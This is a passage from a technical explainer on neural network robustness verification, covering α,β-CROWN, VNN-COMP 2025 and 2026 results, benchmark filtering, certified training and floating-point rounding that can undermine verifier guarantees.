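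The leading tool, α,β-CROWN, builds on CROWN's linear bounds and runs on a GPU. The α part tightens the bounds by gradient ascent, and the β part incorporates the constraints from the splits. The tool also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that every true solution satisfies but some relaxed solutions violate. For smaller networks, it can switch to a mixed-integer program.

### Robust, counterexample found or unknown

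With a time limit, a complete verifier can return "robust", "counterexample found" or "unknown". The first two answers are as reliable as they would be without the limit. "Unknown" is not evidence for or against robustness, although the verifier may still have a sound bound that proves a weaker statement. In the triangle network, a verifier that stops early still proves that the worst case is at most 0.6.

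When a verifier answers "unknown" for some images, a network's robustness is known only to within a range. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers to be easy to certify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The perturbations are bounded in the l_infinity norm. Ladner and colleagues list the results. TinyImageNet is a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes.

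| Dataset and radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
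| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

At radius 2/255, the verifier did not establish whether the wide CIFAR-10 network is more robust than the narrower one, because it timed out on some images. It proved 60.3% of images robust for the wide network and 66.0% for the narrower one. If all the timed-out images are robust, the true robust accuracies are 74.6% and 72.6%.

Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 questions timed out. At 1,000 seconds each, they took about 35 days of computing time.

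### Results of the verification competition

Researchers have held VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verifiers, every year since 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit. Tools run on cloud machines of equal cost, and most teams choose one with a single GPU. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an unknown earns nothing, which discourages guessing.

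α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that it solved 2,575 instances in the main track, which is 95.4% of the total. In 2026 it solved 3,164, or 93.8%. This does not mean that the tool got worse, because the main track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and took in several harder ones. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark, the share it solved rose from 64.5% to 80%, though the two years may not have used the same images.

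Vibecheck, a new tool, came second in 2026 with 3,108 instances. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 2,679 and 2,637.

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on nine of the 2026 benchmarks. Where the report gives only a total budget, the time limit is an average.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
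|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| safeNLP (sentence classification) | 4,000 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| SAT ReLU (encoded 3-SAT formulas) | 100 to 35,000 | 100 s | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| VGG-16 (ImageNet) | 138 million | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
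| CORA (small images) | 0.6 to 1.1 million | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| certified training | not reported | 6 min | 27 | 11 | 22 |

The last five rows account for 190 of the 209 instances that α,β-CROWN failed to solve in the whole main track.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The tool solved every instance for VGG-16, which has 138 million parameters, but left 38% unsolved for transformers with about 70,000. In some of the VGG-16 instances only one pixel can change, which probably leaves few neurons undecided. Transformers contain more kinds of nonlinearity than ReLU networks, and a verifier has to relax each of them.

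In 2017, Katz and colleagues' solver took days on some of the ACAS Xu properties and did not finish on others. Now three tools solve all 186 instances within the time limit, and α,β-CROWN takes about two seconds on many of them.

The SAT ReLU benchmark uses the hardness proof to generate test cases. Each instance encodes a random 3-SAT formula with up to 100 variables as a network with one hidden layer, which has as many neurons as in Sälzer and Lange's construction. Half of the formulas have a solution. Four tools solved all 100 instances. This is consistent with NP-hardness, because 100 variables is few for a modern SAT solver.

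These instances also show that finding a counterexample can be much easier than proving that none exists. The tools NNV and n2v found counterexamples for all 50 formulas with a solution but did not prove that any of the other 50 had no counterexample.

### How the choice of instances affects success rates

A verifier's success rate depends on the instances as well as the tool. The safeNLP benchmark makes up almost a third of the main track, and its networks have a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without it, α,β-CROWN's success rate falls from 93.8% to 90.9%.

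Many benchmark designers filter their instances. For CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, they removed the images that plain CROWN bounds could certify. For the vision transformers, they also removed images for which an attack succeeded. The remaining instances fall in a middle range, like the triangle classifiers with margins between 0.4 and 0.6, where neither a simple bound nor a simple attack is enough.

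This effect is strong in the certified-training benchmark, which has 60 instances from the six networks above, chosen by how long α,β-CROWN had taken on them. For each network, the designer picked two instances that took under 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds and three that timed out. α,β-CROWN failed on 37% of these instances in the competition, whereas it had timed out on only 5% of the full set of 60,000 questions.

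The tool SuperSimple helps separate easy instances from hard ones. It runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, without branching. It solved 1,551 instances, or 46% of the main track.

| Tool | Counterexamples found | Properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| SuperSimple | 1,007 | 544 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1,182 | 1,982 |

Attacks alone therefore find most of the counterexamples, and the more elaborate methods matter mainly for proofs. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of branching, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and has results for only 17 of the 24 benchmarks. It solved 149 of 150 instances on a malware-detection benchmark. On CIFAR-100 it proved none, as expected after the filtering, while α,β-CROWN proved 127.

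Verification difficulty also depends on how a network is written. ReluSplitter, a program by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, makes a network harder to verify by replacing it with one that computes the same function but has more undecided neurons. α,β-CROWN solved 77.7% of the ReluSplitter instances in 2025 and all of a smaller set in 2026.

Participants influence the selection too. A benchmark enters the main track only if at least half of them vote for it, and teams can tune their tools to known benchmarks. The results therefore show what current tools can do on problems the field considers worth attempting. To measure how fast difficulty grows with the number of undecided neurons, researchers would need families of networks that vary in that number but are otherwise comparable.

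### Why trained networks are often easier than the worst case

A small radius leaves few neurons undecided. In the triangle network around the input (1, 0.5, 0), no neuron can switch while ε is below 0.25, so the verifier has nothing to search. Between 0.25 and 0.5, four neurons are undecided, and above 0.5 all six are.

Training can further reduce the number of undecided neurons. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) illustrate in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* why this number matters more than network size. In their example, a network with 1,000 neurons, 100 of them undecided, is probably much easier to verify than a network with 200 neurons, all undecided.

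With an hour per image, a mixed-integer verifier proved robustness at a radius of 0.1 for only 19 of the first 100 MNIST test images. The network had been trained on attacked images. The training was then changed in stages, and the limit for the resulting networks was 120 seconds per image.

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| on attacked images | 99.17% | 19% | 2,970 s |
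| with a penalty on large weights | 99.00% | 82.17% | 22 s |
| and with small weights set to zero | 98.99% | 89.13% | 12 s |
| and with some ReLU neurons removed | 98.94% | 91.58% | 6 s |

The first two changes give the solver fewer variables to handle. Xiao and colleagues then added a penalty aimed directly at undecided neurons,

−tanh(1 + ul)

where l and u are again the limits on a neuron's input. If l and u lie far from zero on opposite sides, the product ul is very negative and the penalty is close to 1. If they lie far from zero on the same side, it is close to −1. Training therefore pushes neurons to stay on or stay off throughout the ball. This made verification another 4 to 13 times faster, and the resulting MNIST network reached 94.33% proved robust at 0.49 seconds per image.

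The limits l and u must be reasonably tight, because loose limits make decided neurons look undecided. In the third layer of the MNIST networks, simple interval bounds overestimated the number of undecided neurons by 128.5%. A more careful version, which uses more memory and training time, reduced the overestimate to less than 36.8%.

On MNIST, the gain lowered ordinary accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point. The loss is much larger on harder images such as CIFAR-10, where ordinary training reaches well over 90% but the certified networks from 2026 reach about 84% at radius 2/255 and 57% at radius 8/255. Since 2018, the proved share has grown from 45.9% to 66.0% at the smaller radius and from 20.3% to 35.5% at the larger one. Part of this growth may come from better verifiers and longer time limits.

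*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) finds that progress at larger radii has stalled for methods that train on interval bounds. After careful tuning, some of the oldest methods still offer trade-offs between accuracy and certified robustness that newer ones do not beat. The paper argues that researchers should aim for networks that take little compute to verify, instead of raising the certified share through longer time limits.

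### When floating-point arithmetic breaks the guarantee

All the proofs so far treat a network as a function of real numbers. A computer rounds its numbers, so the program that runs the network computes a slightly different function. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used an efficient search to find inputs for which this difference contradicted a complete verifier's claims of robustness, in a network they had not built to have such inputs.

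One might hope to solve this by making the verifier's own arithmetic exact. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, explain why that is not enough. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216

The exact answer is 1. In single precision, a computer that works from left to right gets 0, because it cannot store 16,777,217 and rounds it down. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. The result depends on the number format and the order of the operations, and parallel hardware may change that order between runs.

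An attacker can use such a sum as a switch, so that the network behaves well in exact arithmetic and on some machines but misclassifies most inputs on another. A verifier that correctly bounds the exact function will still certify the network. Szász and colleagues built networks with such backdoors, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs of the deployed versions. These were deliberate attacks, so they do not show how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary network.

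Rounding has also complicated the scoring of VNN-COMP. In 2025 the organizers found counterexamples that violated the property on one machine but not on another. They published two sets of scores, one exact and one that allowed an error of one millionth when checking counterexamples. On CIFAR-100, NNV classified 190 of 200 instances as robust while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so their answers conflicted on at least 19. Exact scoring penalized neither tool, but 19 of NNV's answers counted as wrong with the tolerance.

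Ladner and colleagues point out that a property can hold as stated but fail when a tolerance relaxes its constraints. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the allowed region. If its output falls short of violating the property by no more than 0.0001, the tool that reported it still gets its points, but tools that proved the property lose none.

These checks can catch a false proof only if someone finds a counterexample. In 2026, ACT declared all 200 vision-transformer instances robust, while no other tool proved more than 123. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already filtered out most instances with known attacks. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this by planting counterexamples that standard attacks are likely to miss. In 2026, NeuralSAT received eight penalties on it and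 α,β-CROWN received one. The organizers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof of robustness.

One can instead verify the floating-point program itself, which removes the gap between the model and the code but makes the problem much harder. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 tasks. Without a model of the mathematical library, the verifier ESBMC answered 162 correctly and none incorrectly. It ran out of time on 539 and out of memory on 211. Another verifier, CBMC, gave 371 correct answers but also reported 121 violations that did not exist.
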